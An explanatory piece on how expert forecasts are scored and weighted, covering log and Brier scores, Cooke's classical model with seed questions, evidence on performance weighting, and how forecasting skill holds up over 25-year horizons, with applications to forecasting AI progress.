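Some scores give a false "never" an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score, for example, is $-\ln(p)$ when an event given probability $p$ happens. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* when scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters had answered in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues changed each zero to 1% before using the logarithmic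 score. A zero in such a survey may only mean "less than 5%", so it would be unfair to treat it as a claim of impossibility.

### When the scorer decides

When a question's criteria are vague, the scorer's interpretation can reverse the verdict on an expert. Imagine an expert makes ten forecasts of 80% each. Six of the events clearly happened, one clearly didn't, and whether the other three did depends on how the questions are read. A strict scorer counts six successes, finds the expert overconfident, and gives her a Brier score of 0.28, worse than she would have got by always saying 50%. A generous scorer counts nine, finds her underconfident, and gives her 0.10. Levermore had to make this kind of choice about history essays.

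To test whether a question is clear, Tetlock and colleagues recommend imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future. If she would have to ask what the question means, it isn't clear enough. They admit some of their own questions failed this test, because it wasn't obvious what makes a country a "formally declared nuclear power".

A clear question can also become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that the necessary information may be private, or that the agency that collected it may have stopped. Both happen easily in AI. AI Impacts calls something "feasible" if a leading lab could build it within a year, but judging that requires facts that labs don't publish. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so by 2040 nobody may still be running the test that a forecast names.

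### Testing the experts first

Researchers can test experts on questions that can be checked sooner than their forecasts, and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to do this, the classical model, in the 1980s. Researchers have used it in studies of nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Before giving their opinions on the real subject, the experts answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. In one American study of food-borne illness, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

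These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With $N$ questions, the model measures the mismatch as

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share that should fall in bin $k$ and $s_k$ is the share that did. Her calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large.

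Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For Dora, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, so $T$ is 0.89 and her score is 0.83. For Emil, they contain 2, 3, 3 and 2. Four of the ten true answers fell outside his ranges, which should have contained nine in ten, and his score is 0.10.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The model multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If Dora and Emil are equally informative and both pass the cutoff, her opinion counts about eight times as much as his.

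Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 5%. Only about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts should score that low. Some of the low scores arise because the questions share causes, which makes their answers correlated. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed when the questions were correlated. The correlation was weaker in the three real studies Calleo examined, where 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. By a rough calculation, about a fifth of calibrated experts would fail at that level of correlation, far fewer than three quarters.

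### Does the weighting help?

Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers had judged the results using the same formula and questions that they used to set the weights.

A better test is to hold some questions back. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 studies, it did better in 42.

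Performance weighting won these comparisons on calibration multiplied by informativeness, because it gave narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weighting did better on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weighting is therefore a good way to get a more useful answer from a panel, but these results don't show that it makes the panel better calibrated.

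Much of the improvement in single best estimates also came from combining experts' whole ranges instead of averaging their middle estimates. In the salmonella question, the true answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but combining their whole ranges and then taking the middle gave a number close to 200, even with equal weights. Across 570 forecasts, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining whole ranges equally, and 1.65 times as large as performance weighting. Performance weighting therefore reduced errors by only a little more than a tenth compared with equal weighting.

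Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen, who first questioned whether the advantage would last beyond the seed questions, found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant one when they expanded the set to 40. They and Clemen had held back one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair to performance weighting because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the new weights are then tested on that same question.

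Performance weighting probably helps, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable studies. Experts are also usually tested on only ten questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but say such differences are usually present.

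The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of experts. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where each true answer fell within each expert's range. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between the experts explained less than 2%.

### What could serve as test questions for AI?

Good seed questions for judgements about today's AI shouldn't be hard to find. A researcher could run a new model on a few hundred work tasks, keep the results private, and ask experts to give a range for the share of tasks it passed in bookkeeping, translation or legal drafting. The METR trial of programmers was nearly a seed question, since the outside experts forecast a result they couldn't look up. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi likewise suggest using measurements that somebody has made but not published.

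The questions should also depend on different technologies. Calleo calculates that if the underlying errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Ten benchmarks for the same language model would be a poor set. One that included robot hands, speech recognition and driving would be better, though few experts know all of these fields well.

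Researchers don't yet have a standard set of questions for testing experts' calibration. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that public forecasting tests such as ForecastBench don't yet cover the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts simple calibration exercises before they estimate how much AI helps attackers. The exercises may make experts less overconfident, but this is different from giving more weight to the experts who score better.

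Good seed questions are much harder to find for a 20-year forecast. An ideal one would have taken 20 years to resolve, and the experts must not already know the answer. Any seed question about AI that researchers can use soon will test what experts know about the present or how well they predict a year or two ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on such questions may not be well calibrated on distant, vaguer ones.

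### From five years to twenty-five

Forecasting skill seems to last over short periods. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied two seasons of a tournament on world politics and describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Long-range forecasts are rarer and less accurate. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Fye and colleagues judged about 38% of technology forecasts successful when the forecasts covered up to ten years, but only 14% of longer ones.

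Tetlock and colleagues collected some of the few 25-year forecasts that have been scored. They asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. They chose these slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average | Rise in error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
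| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and as forecasts got longer, accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast on borders. Accuracy therefore lasted longer in the subject where expertise helped with the shorter forecasts. This gives some support for testing experts on near dates, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear result depends on just India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study also compares groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who did best at five years did best at 25. The results may not carry over to AI, which has changed much faster than national borders.

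In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy was not linked to their beliefs about long-term risks. Nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are correct, so this result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasts.

One reason skill might not carry over is that people are bad at adding up risk over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent. If an AI expert gives a task a 20% chance of being automated within five years, and the rate stays the same, she should give it a $1 - 0.8^4 = 59\%$ chance within 20 years. If she instead says 30% for 20 years without expecting progress to slow, her five-year forecast may be well calibrated while her 20-year forecast is much too low. A survey could catch this by asking for both numbers, showing her the 59%, and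 letting her explain or change her answer.
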